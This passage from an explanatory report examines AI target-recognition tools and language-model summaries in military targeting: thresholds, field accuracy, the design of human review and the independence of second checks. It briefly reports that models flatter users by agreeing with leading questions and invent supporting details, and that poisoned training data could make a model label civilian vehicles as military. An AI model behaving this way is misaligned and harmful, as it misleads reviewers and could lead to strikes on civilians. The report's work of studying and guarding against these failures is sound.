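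Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real targets. The table shows how this might work in the first district. The last column gives the total loss if forces attacked everything the tool flagged, counting each missed target as 1 and each wrong strike as 20.

| Threshold | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Military objects missed | Share of alerts that are right | Total loss |
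|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 47.5 | 5 | 49% | 955 |
| Medium | 35 | 9.5 | 15 | 79% | 205 |
| High | 20 | 0.95 | 30 | 95% | 49 |

Attacking nothing would miss 50 targets, for a loss of 50. At the high threshold, attacking on every alert without human review is therefore barely better than attacking nothing, and at the low threshold it is 19 times worse. The low threshold makes sense only if people examine each alert before anyone acts on it.

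A commander cannot satisfy the law of war with this calculation, because the law sets no percentage threshold and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A commander who can get a clear photograph in ten minutes must get it, even if p is already 0.96. The formula compares attacking with holding fire but leaves out the option of looking again, which is often the best choice.

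The sum is also open to a moral objection, because it lets one side's military gain outweigh the deaths of people who never agreed to the exchange, and the attacker chooses the numbers in it. It also gives every wrong strike the same weight, whether it kills one driver or a classroom of children.

The formula is still useful because it shows how someone has already weighed wrong strikes against missed targets, perhaps without noticing. If engineers leave the threshold at 0.5 and the staff treat whatever appears on the screen as a target, they are acting as though a wrong strike were no worse than a missed target. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrong strike is four times as bad. Few commanders would defend either judgement in public. A commander who accepts 0.95 should know that 50 in every 1,000 strikes on objects right at that threshold would be wrong.

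### Why tools do worse in the field

All of this assumes that the tool performs as well in use as it did in testing. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did not. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program worked well in ideal conditions. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", Simpson said, but it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

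That is a calibration gap of about 65 points. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had failed in "real conditions", but the changes Defense One describes were in the viewing angle and the number of missiles. Simpson gave rough figures for one experimental program and blamed its training data, so the episode is weak evidence of how accurate tools are in 2026. It does show why a high threshold may miss this kind of error. The same weights produce both the label and the score, so an unfamiliar image can throw off both.

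Maven had similar trouble with new terrain and weather. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that models trained on desert footage fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off. The scores recovered after vendors retrained the models on new satellite images of Russian tanks, but the retraining took time and happened after the war had begun.

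An enemy can also create misleading images. A good decoy resembles the training images, so it may score as highly as a real launcher, and raising the threshold won't remove it. A 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes researchers using tape to make an image-recognition system confidently mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It also warns that an enemy who tampered with training data could make a model consistently label civilian vehicles as military.

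Adding an earlier filter can make a test result misleading even when nothing else has changed. Suppose the 950 civilian objects in the first district are 850 cars that look nothing like military vehicles and 100 lorries that do. The tool wrongly flags 8.5 of the cars and 39 of the lorries, which together give the 5 percent false-alarm rate. The staff then add a filter that removes the cars before the tool runs. If they still assume that rate, they will expect five wrong alerts among the lorries and think that 90 percent of all alerts are right. The tool will actually produce 39 wrong alerts, and only 54 percent of all alerts will be right.

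Ranking has a similar effect. If software sorts thousands of objects and forwards the 20 highest-scoring ones, the list will tend to include the civilian objects that the software mislabelled with the most confidence.

### Reported accuracy

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from a Bloomberg report in early 2024. According to *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article that relays the findings, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to the Pentagon but applies them to "objects" in general and to any bad weather, so it is safer to describe them as applying only to tanks and snow.

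York gives no count of false alarms, so readers cannot work out from the figures what share of Maven's alerts were right. Reports from the project's early days have the same problem. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent for the first model a week into its combat trials. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true, because a tool can recognise most vehicles and still produce more false alerts than correct ones.

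The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which is in charge of Maven's imagery models, has made a much stronger claim. In May 2024, about ten weeks after the Bloomberg report, its director, Frank Whitworth, said its models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". Nadibaidze and colleagues quote the remark without supporting figures, and Whitworth may have meant different models or easier conditions. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, which is a reason to be cautious about both claims.

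Newer public evidence is mostly descriptive. Manson reports that developers recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. She adds that accuracy at sea "is not where anyone would want it to be", and that spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. Current models probably do better than 60 percent in familiar conditions, but nobody has published figures on how much better.

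A tool that produces many false alarms can still be useful for searching. Kraus recounts that during one American raid, an early Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. This is a good reason to show analysts low-confidence detections, but not to attack based on them.

### Confidence expressed in words

A language model may write that a building is "almost certainly" a command post, or that it is 90 percent confident. It produces those phrases as it does all its text, by choosing words that are probable given what came before. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that the outputs of such models are inherently probabilistic. The model may have picked up "almost certainly" from the tone of the reports it was summarising, and its "90 percent" need not come from the image detector or from any record of past success.

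The wording can mislead trained readers in particular. American intelligence agencies use a standard scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. An officer who knows the scale may assume the model follows it. Even if it did, "likely" would mean at most 80 percent, well below a 0.95 threshold.

Staff can test these phrases as they would test a numerical score, by collecting a few hundred statements in which the model wrote "almost certainly" and checking what proportion were true. Until they have done this, they should not treat the phrase as evidence. Asking the model the same question ten times is no substitute, because it measures only how consistent the answers are, and all ten may repeat an error in the underlying report.

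A summary also combines several claims. If it makes five independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, there is only a 77 percent chance that all five are right. The errors may be hard to spot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI tools the Air Force tested for writing plans of attack made subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A summary should therefore give the detector's own score next to each claim that depends on it, so that the reader sees "a launcher (0.62)" rather than just "a launcher".

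### Setting a threshold and keeping it current

A staff should start with local test data. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Navy, stresses that data must represent the operational setting. This means recent images from the same sensors, angles, season and area, including images of civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. The staff should sample them at random from whatever reaches the tool after earlier filters. People who have not seen the tool's labels should establish what each image shows. They also need to examine some objects that the tool did not flag, to learn what it misses.

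A small test is weak evidence that a tool is accurate. To be 95 percent sure that at least 95 percent of a tool's labels are right, testers need 59 correct labels in a row. If one label is wrong, they need 93 labels in total, including the wrong one. Testers may never find that many examples of a rare type of launcher, in which case they should record the tool as untested for that type.

Next, the commander rather than the engineers sets the loss ratio, with legal advice. For each type of object and each setting, the staff then find the score at which the measured share of correct labels passes the resulting threshold. They should measure that share in the band of scores just above the cut-off, not across all alerts together. If 80 alerts are right 99 percent of the time and 20 weaker ones are right 80 percent of the time, the whole group is right 95 percent of the time, but one in five of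 the weaker alerts is wrong.

With a required probability of 0.95, the resulting register might look like this (the results are invented):

| Object and setting | Local test result | How staff may use the label | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in open desert, drone camera | 294 of 300 labels right at scores of 0.90 to 0.95 | As one piece of evidence for positive identification, from 0.90 upwards | In 30 days |
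| Tank in snow, same camera | 60 of 100 right at the same scores | As a lead for an analyst | After retraining |
| Missile launcher in a town | Only 12 examples | As a lead, marked "untested here" | When there are enough examples |

Thirty days is a starting point, and a fast-moving campaign may need weekly checks. Staff should also test again whenever the software, sensor, season or area changes. A change in the base rate, the share of objects that are military, is easier to miss. If 98 percent of "military" labels were right when half the objects were military, only about 72 percent will be right when one object in 20 is military, even though the tool works as before.

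Several signs suggest that a threshold has become outdated between checks. The number of alerts per hundred images may jump with no report of enemy movement, or the average score may drift. Analysts may reject more labels than they used to, or later images may reveal decoys and burnt-out tanks among the supposed targets. A fall in rejections may also be a warning sign, because reviewers may have stopped checking. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." When any of these signs appears, the staff should treat the labels only as leads until they have tested a fresh sample.

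A staff can start from the results of national testing. In 2024 the NGA began a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). MeriTalk reports that the agency has since written formal evaluation criteria, introduced a standard "model card" and accredited two models, one of them part of Maven. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require such a card before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the tests done, the training data and the known ways the model fails. An accredited model still needs a local test, because its card can't show how it will perform in current local conditions, such as snow.

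A staff may have no local data when a war begins. The United States began collecting images of Chinese vessels in 2023, which is the right approach for a conflict that planners can foresee. Without such data, analysts can use the tool to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to identify a target.

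## Designing the review of one recommendation

A person reviews each label that passes its threshold or that staff treat as a lead. The information the reviewer sees, and the order in which it appears, affect whether they notice a mistake. Suppose software on a drone feed has labelled a lorry beside a barn as a rocket launcher. One reviewer must decide whether the label is right before any commander considers an attack.

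### Judging before the label appears

If the screen shows a box round a lorry with the words "rocket launcher", the reviewer starts from the system's classification. The screen could instead show the footage unlabelled and reveal the label only after the reviewer has recorded what they think the object is. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think as they decide. Checklists and compulsory pauses are other examples, and doctors and pilots used both long before AI.

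Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 adults online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In some versions, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In others, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button to ask for the suggestion.

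When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. A forcing step raised that to 27 percent, still well below the 49 percent for people with no AI. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than waiting.

The steps also seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with the steps (57 percent) and without them (56 percent). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that the steps lowered accuracy on the rest from roughly 72 to 67 percent. The steps are still worthwhile for a tool that nominates targets, because accepting a false nomination is usually worse than refusing a correct one.

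Later tests have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI advice to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps were especially ineffective among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

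People may not keep a first judgement even after recording it. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, most participants reversed theirs when a robot disagreed at random. The record is useful mainly because software can compare it with the final answer and treat a change differently depending on its direction. A reviewer who moves from "launcher" to "not sure" should need no justification, but one who moves from "not sure" to "launcher" should have to point to something other than the AI's label, such as a clearer frame.

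The software should also ask how sure the reviewer is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI, and found that people were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they had been more confident in their own. Cases where an unsure reviewer switches to the AI's answer therefore need the closest scrutiny. The West Point survey by Kahn and colleagues included another simple aid: it reminded participants of their first answer before they could revise it.

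Agreement between the reviewer and the tool also needs care. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage advice more when it matched their own judgement. But a match adds no evidence if the reviewer and the tool are both judging the same blurred frame.

Even with the label hidden, a reviewer who sees only flagged vehicles knows that the tool suspects each one. Staff can mix in ordinary vehicles that the tool did not flag. If one case in five is one of these, reviewing takes about 25 percent longer, but reviewers can no longer safely assume that each vehicle is probably a launcher.

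### Explanations and raw evidence

After the reviewer has answered, the screen shows the label, and designers must decide what to put beside it. They often choose an explanation, such as that the vehicle has a row of tubes on a heavy chassis. People tend to like explanations but often catch no more errors with them than without them.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eye movements of participants considering AI advice about a hospital shift plan. Participants welcomed the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. Participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they needed to check.

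*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a large randomised study in which clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one. The difference between those two drops was not statistically significant.

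Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewer still with a full one.

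For the lorry, a link that opens the sharpest frame at full size, with the supposed tubes circled, gives the reviewer something to check, while "launcher, because of its shape" does not. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, which suggests making it easy. Busy reviewers may open the original footage if it is one click away, but probably won't if it sits in another system behind another password.

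Giving the reviewer more material is not enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often participants followed the AI but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

### A required search for contrary evidence

An explanation of a label usually lists only reasons to believe it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing people reasons against the AI's advice when their trust in it was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. This reduced misplaced reliance and made their decisions more accurate. A targeting screen could show the signs for and against the label "launcher" side by side, at the same size.

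The reviewer should also have to name the most likely innocent alternative and check something that would distinguish it from a military target. The alternative might be a lorry carrying pipes, and the check might be a view from the side or footage from an hour earlier. Software can help by suggesting which view to get. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar proposal for sepsis, in which the tool suggests the laboratory tests that would most reduce a doctor's uncertainty.

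There is less evidence for this requirement than for judging first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says earlier work showed that people over-rely less on a suggestion when they must consider why it might be wrong. The earlier work appears to be the meal experiment, but none of that experiment's three steps required this. The requirement is still sensible, because a wrong label often goes uncorrected when nobody looks for the fact that would contradict it.

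A reviewer who reports "no contrary evidence found" should have to list what they searched. Otherwise, no one else can tell whether they searched carefully or at all.

### Showing how reliable the tool is

Psychologists have studied how to present the reliability of aids that query a target's transponder, as the IFF equipment on Patriot and Aegis does. These aids report a friend if they receive the right reply and "unknown" if they do not.

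In a 2009 experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people an aid of this kind in a simulated combat task. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. In a 2011 follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display the aid's reliability during the task and found that the format affected how well people used the information.

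*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a similar test with underwater mines. The aid's false-alarm rate changed partway through, and the researchers told one group about the change. That group kept a fairly steady standard for calling something a mine, while the other group's standard seemed to shift with the aid. But when the false-alarm rate was high, participants were worse at telling mines from other objects than they were without the aid. Telling people about a change in the aid can help them decide how cautious to be without necessarily helping them identify objects more accurately.

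Findings on confidence scores for individual answers are less encouraging. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment on predicting incomes. People trusted the AI more when it showed higher confidence, but the experimenters found no evidence that the scores made people's decisions more accurate. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence statement to an explanation made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues read the wider research more favourably. They think scores can help people rely on advice appropriately, but only if the scores are well calibrated, which is hard to achieve.

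The reviewer should see the tool's score alongside its local test record, such as "right on 60 of 100 similar images in snow" or "untested here".

### Summaries written by a language model

The screen may also show a language model's summary of the target folder. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that developers advertise such models to military analysts for briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations. There appear to be no public figures on how often summaries of target folders are wrong, but language models have three known faults that matter here.

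The first is omission. If nine reports mention rocket launchers in the district and a tenth says that the farm has just bought irrigation pipes, a short summary may leave out the tenth, and the reader would not know. Stein warns that reviewers tend to assume nothing is wrong when a machine flags nothing, and that they may look less widely for other explanations once a system has framed the issue. The software should list every document it searched, including those the summary does not use, and put conflicting reports in a separate box that the model cannot shorten.

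A model can also invent details. For example, it might say a reloading vehicle was nearby because reports about launchers often mention one. Every factual sentence should link to the frame or passage that supports it, and the software should mark any sentence without a link. The linked source may not support the sentence, so the reviewer needs to open the links that the identification depends on. Checking three links at 20 seconds each adds a minute.

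The remaining fault is the model's tendency to agree with the user. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A reviewer who types "confirm that this is a launcher" may therefore get more support for that identification than one who types "what could this vehicle be?" Staff should use fixed, neutral questions and keep the reviewer's first judgement out of the model's input. They can test for the problem by asking about the same folder twice, suggesting once that the vehicle is military and once that it is civilian. If the answer changes to match the suggestion, it is not evidence of what the vehicle is.

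Staff can ask a model for the best case against the label, but that case also needs links to the source evidence, because a model can invent evidence against the label, such as a farmer, as easily as evidence for it, such as a reloading vehicle.

### What the reviewer writes and how refusal works

Before finishing, the reviewer should write two or three sentences stating what they saw, in which image, and why it fits the conclusion better than the innocent alternative. Stein argues that writing down reasons makes people engage with the evidence and gives others something to challenge, but that a record which merely repeats the machine's reasoning no longer serves the purpose of a review. The software should therefore not fill in the reasons or offer a draft.

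A long form would probably do less good than a signed sentence. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer commission and omission errors. Following procedure did not by itself give the same protection. A dozen tick-boxes mostly encourage compliance, whereas a signed sentence at least requires the reviewer to make a claim that could turn out to be false.

Refusing a recommendation should be as easy as accepting it. If refusing requires a long justification and accepting takes one click, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. The screen should show three answers at equal size: "launcher", "not a launcher" and "cannot tell". Choosing "cannot tell" should prompt more observation of the vehicle and block approval in the meantime. A refusal should stay attached to the recommendation so that nobody can send the same evidence to a more lenient reviewer as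 though it were new.

Some refusals will be mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. This split alone does not show that people reject correct advice more readily than wrong advice, because overriding at random would produce the same split if the AI were right about 68 percent of the time. For targeting, the sensible response is to keep watching a refused vehicle where possible, so that staff can correct the refusal if the vehicle raises its tubes to fire.

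### Helping with each stage instead of recommending

All these steps are for a tool that gives a final answer, which a person then checks. Some cockpit researchers have instead tried tools that help at each stage of the pilot's thinking and leave the conclusion to the pilot.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a tablet aid. The simplest was a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. The third highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare, but made no recommendations. The fourth provided both the highlights and the emergency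 recommendations.

In the Hamburg case, the aid recommended Hanover, which looked sensible but was filling up with other diverted flights. The aid did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in its table.

| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain table |
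|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendations-only version produced significantly more of these mistakes than the plain table. With eight pilots in each group, the experiment cannot show that the combined version is safer than recommendations alone. But it shows that professionals can overlook an obvious question when a machine offers a plausible answer. In the recommendations-only group, only two pilots considered the traffic, and both were among the three who set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves.

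The highlights caused some bias too. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were fine. Preparation helped less when the pilots faced a kind of emergency they had not planned for.

Several pilots suggested seeing recommendations only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to a captain who avoids naming a preferred airport first, because the first officer would simply agree. More than half the pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid took into account.

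A targeting tool could work similarly. In quiet hours it would show the reviewer what normally moves on the local roads and which farms use heavy lorries. When an unfamiliar vehicle appeared, it would collect the vehicle's recent movements and the available views. The reviewer would propose an identification, and the tool would list the remaining checks and the facts it had no data on. Nobody appears to have published a test of this in targeting. An analyst who moves to a new district every day would also have less background to build on than a pilot on a regular route.

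### One lorry on two screens

Suppose the suspected launcher is really a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The weak screen opens with a still image, a yellow box and the words "rocket launcher, 0.93". Below them, a summary describes the identification as "almost certain" and mentions recent rocket fire in the district. The screen has one large "Approve" button and a small link to a refusal form. The reviewer looks for tubes, sees long cylinders on the back of the lorry and approves the identification after 21 seconds.

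The stronger screen first shows unlabelled footage of the lorry and its surroundings, with a prompt to identify the lorry. The reviewer answers "cannot tell, lorry with long tubes" and enters 50 percent confidence. The software locks that answer, keeps it in view and reveals the label, with a note that the tool is "untested here" because the staff have only 12 local examples.

The reviewer then sees the signs for and against the label. The tubes and the rocket fire in the district support it, while the lack of a crew or supporting vehicles counts against it. Each sign links to its source. The reviewer has to name an innocent alternative and writes "pipe lorry". The software suggests footage from 50 minutes earlier, which shows two people unloading pipes in a field. The reviewer chooses "not a launcher" and writes two sentences explaining why. The review takes four minutes.

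The pipes might not have been visible in the earlier footage, in which case the reviewer might have got it wrong on either screen. If an attack had followed, investigators would have had very different records depending on which screen the reviewer had used.

| What investigators would ask | Record from the weak screen | Record from the stronger screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepted the label, and when? | A name and a time | A name and a time |
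| What did the reviewer think before seeing it? | Nothing | "Cannot tell, lorry with long tubes", 50 percent confident |
| What could the reviewer see? | The label, score and summary | Every image and document offered, with dates and the software version |
| What did the reviewer open? | Nothing beyond the first screen | Each file, with the time spent on it |
| Did anyone consider an innocent explanation? | Nothing | "Pipe lorry", and the footage checked for it |
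| Why did the reviewer accept the label? | Nothing | Two sentences that investigators can compare with the images |

The weak record would prove that a named officer pressed a button after 21 seconds, but it could not show whether the officer was an expert who recognised the vehicle or someone who trusted the box. The stronger record could show whether the footage was too poor, the reviewer misread it, or the label changed the reviewer's mind. It still could not prove that the reviewer thought carefully, because people can open a file without studying it, and reviewers who fear blame may learn to write sentences that sound safe.

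### Time and irritation

The stronger review takes more than 11 times as long. Whether a staff can spare four minutes depends on how many targets it takes on, but the design of the review also affects how long it takes. A compulsory 30-second wait always adds 30 seconds, while help with gathering information can save time, as it did for the pilots after the engine failure. In the heart-attack case, pilots with both highlights and recommendations decided an average of 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, apparently because they had already made a plan and did not have to check the advice from scratch. That difference fell slightly short of statistical significance.

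Forcing steps can also irritate reviewers. Participants in the meal experiment rated the designs with these steps as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the others. When the advice was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. The nurse-scheduling participants also liked explanations that did not change their decisions, so a staff that chooses its screen by satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one. But reviewers who hate a screen may find ways round it, such as typing "pipe lorry" every time.

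Designers can reduce the burden by adding friction only where it is likely to help. In *Adjust for Trust*, forcing people to pause when their trust in the AI was high improved both their reliance on it and their accuracy. A targeting system could treat a long run of quick acceptances as a sign of high trust and add a pause then, though this approach would need its own test.

A plain warning is even easier to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with a medical setting in which warnings reduced the effect of a biased AI on people's decisions. But warnings did not stop Skitka's students or Holbrook's participants from following bad advice, so a warning should not replace the other steps.

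Holding fire should involve none of this friction. A reviewer who spots children beside the lorry should be able to stop the process with one click and write the explanation afterwards.

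## Making a second check independent

Even a reviewer with a well-designed screen will sometimes mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher, so armed forces often ask a second person to approve as well. In a headquarters, however, the second person is usually more likely than normal to miss an error that a colleague has just missed. If each person misses one wrong label in ten, then more will usually get past both than the one in a hundred expected if their errors were independent.

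Two officers who approve the same target usually read the same folder on the same kind of screen, so if the footage is blurred, both see it blurred. The second officer generally knows what the first concluded, and each may look less carefully because the other is looking too.

Rank adds to the problem. At Tenerife airport in 1977, the captain of a KLM airliner began his take-off in fog while a Pan American jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, replied firmly that it was. Nobody in the cockpit objected again, and the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

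### Watching a colleague and checking afresh

The nuclear industry distinguishes watching someone work from checking the result separately. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes peer-checking, in which a colleague stands beside the worker and the two agree on an action before the worker takes it. In independent verification, another person works alone, at a different time, to determine the state of the equipment without relying on what the worker did or said.

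A colleague watching a worker at a valve can stop them before they turn the wrong one, whereas a later check can only find the error. But the colleague has heard the worker explain which valve it is, and may share the worker's mistake. An older Department of Energy standard (1993) bases independent verification on the reasoning that any operator, however skilled, can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same one independently.

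Targeting needs two kinds of check. While there is still time, someone should identify the target without knowing the first answer. Just before firing, when nobody can undo a mistake, two people should compare the target and its coordinates together. A second signature on a target folder often provides neither check, because the officer reads a colleague's conclusion, finds it reasonable and signs.

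### Putting numbers on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident need to know how much a second check reduces the chance of error. Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which defines five levels of dependence between two tasks.

In the table, N is the probability that a checker working alone misses an error, and it is the same for both checkers. The formula gives the probability that the second checker misses an error that the first has missed. Multiplying that probability by N gives the probability that both miss the error. The targeting examples are illustrations, not measurements.

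| Dependence | Probability that the second checker also misses the error | Result if N = 0.10 | Both miss it | Possible example in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 0.010 | Another agency identifies the building from its own sources, without seeing the first answer |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | An analyst in another unit uses a different sensor, but has read the same report about the area |
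| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 | An analyst in the same cell uses different footage after hearing the same briefing |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | An analyst views the same footage and knows the first answer |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | An officer reads only the first reviewer's summary |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)N. This can be read as the second checker repeating the first checker's miss in a share *a* of cases and checking as well as usual in the rest. In the five formulas, *a* is 0, 5, 14, 50 and 100 percent.

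If a reviewer misses 10 percent of errors (N = 0.10), an independent second check catches 90 percent of the errors that get past the first, while a highly dependent one catches 45 percent. A staff could match the benefit of the highly dependent check by helping a single reviewer cut the share of errors missed from 10 percent to 5.5 percent.

Dependence matters even more when the reviewers are good. If each misses 1 percent of errors, two independent reviewers both miss one error in 10,000. That number rises to about six with low dependence and about 50 with high dependence.

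The percentages behind the formulas are engineering judgements. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them partly because they gave believable answers. They had tried 25 percent for low dependence but thought the jump from no dependence was too large. That figure would put the joint miss rate in the table at 0.0325 instead of 0.0145. They advised analysts to use real data wherever it existed. According to Yang and Park, analysts have kept using the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

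Yang and Park have begun to test the formulas with student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power. In eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, so all eight estimates were above THERP's "moderate" level. But each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and a pair that never failed together would have scored zero. The students also performed both actions themselves, so the experiment had no second checker. Nobody appears to have tested the formulas on targeting. They are useful as a warning against multiplying two error rates, but not for predicting how many wrong strikes a headquarters will approve.

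### Where shared errors come from

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up is a better check, although a 3 that looks like an 8 may still cause the same error. If the person waits a day, the second calculation is nearly independent, but someone who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction the first time will probably misunderstand it again. An accountant who works from the customer's false records cannot detect the falsehood.

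Targeting staff face similar errors that need different remedies. Measuring the coordinates again by another method can catch a mistyped digit. A second analyst who has not heard the first analyst's theory may interpret a man's movements differently. If the target folder wrongly lists a school as part of a naval base, an analyst needs evidence from outside the folder.

An error in a shared tool can make several checks fail at once. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician adjusts three safety sensors with the same test equipment. If the chance of misadjusting each sensor is one in 100 and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a million. But if the technician sets up the test equipment wrongly, every sensor will seem to need the same correction. Swain and Guttmann put the risk of misadjusting all three at one in 1,000, allowing for the chance that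 the technician becomes suspicious at the second sensor. A targeting cell has the same problem if three analysts measure positions on the same badly aligned map.

Reviewers who never meet can still make the same errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose a tool produces 100 wrong labels, 90 on clear footage and 10 on dusty footage. Each reviewer misses 2 percent of the clear errors and 82 percent of the dusty ones, or 10 percent overall. If their misses were unrelated, two reviewers would both miss only about one of the 100 errors. Instead, even working in separate buildings, they will both miss about 6.8, nearly all of them dusty. Keeping the reviewers apart does little to prevent this, so one of them needs different imagery of the scene.

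The first person's error can also change the conditions in which the next person works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has since issued guidance asking analysts to consider this change directly instead of only choosing a level of dependence. Once someone has called the lorry a launcher, a drone may follow it, the map may show a red symbol and people on the radio may talk about "the launcher". A later reviewer may take this activity for evidence that it is a launcher.

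Senior approval is often a weak check as well. Swain and Guttmann estimated that when a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve and the operator forgets, there is a 90 percent chance that the supervisor will believe the job was done. Operators nearly always carry out such instructions, so supervisors seldom look. Swain and Guttmann advised analysts not to count the supervisor as a safeguard in such cases. A commander whose staff are usually right has the same reason to approve a target without opening the images.

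### Two people and less effort

In 2000, Skitka and colleagues followed up their flight-simulator experiment by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were about as likely as the solo participants to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and to follow the aid's instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and others repeated the comparison with professional pilots in 2001 and again found that working in a crew did not remove automation bias.

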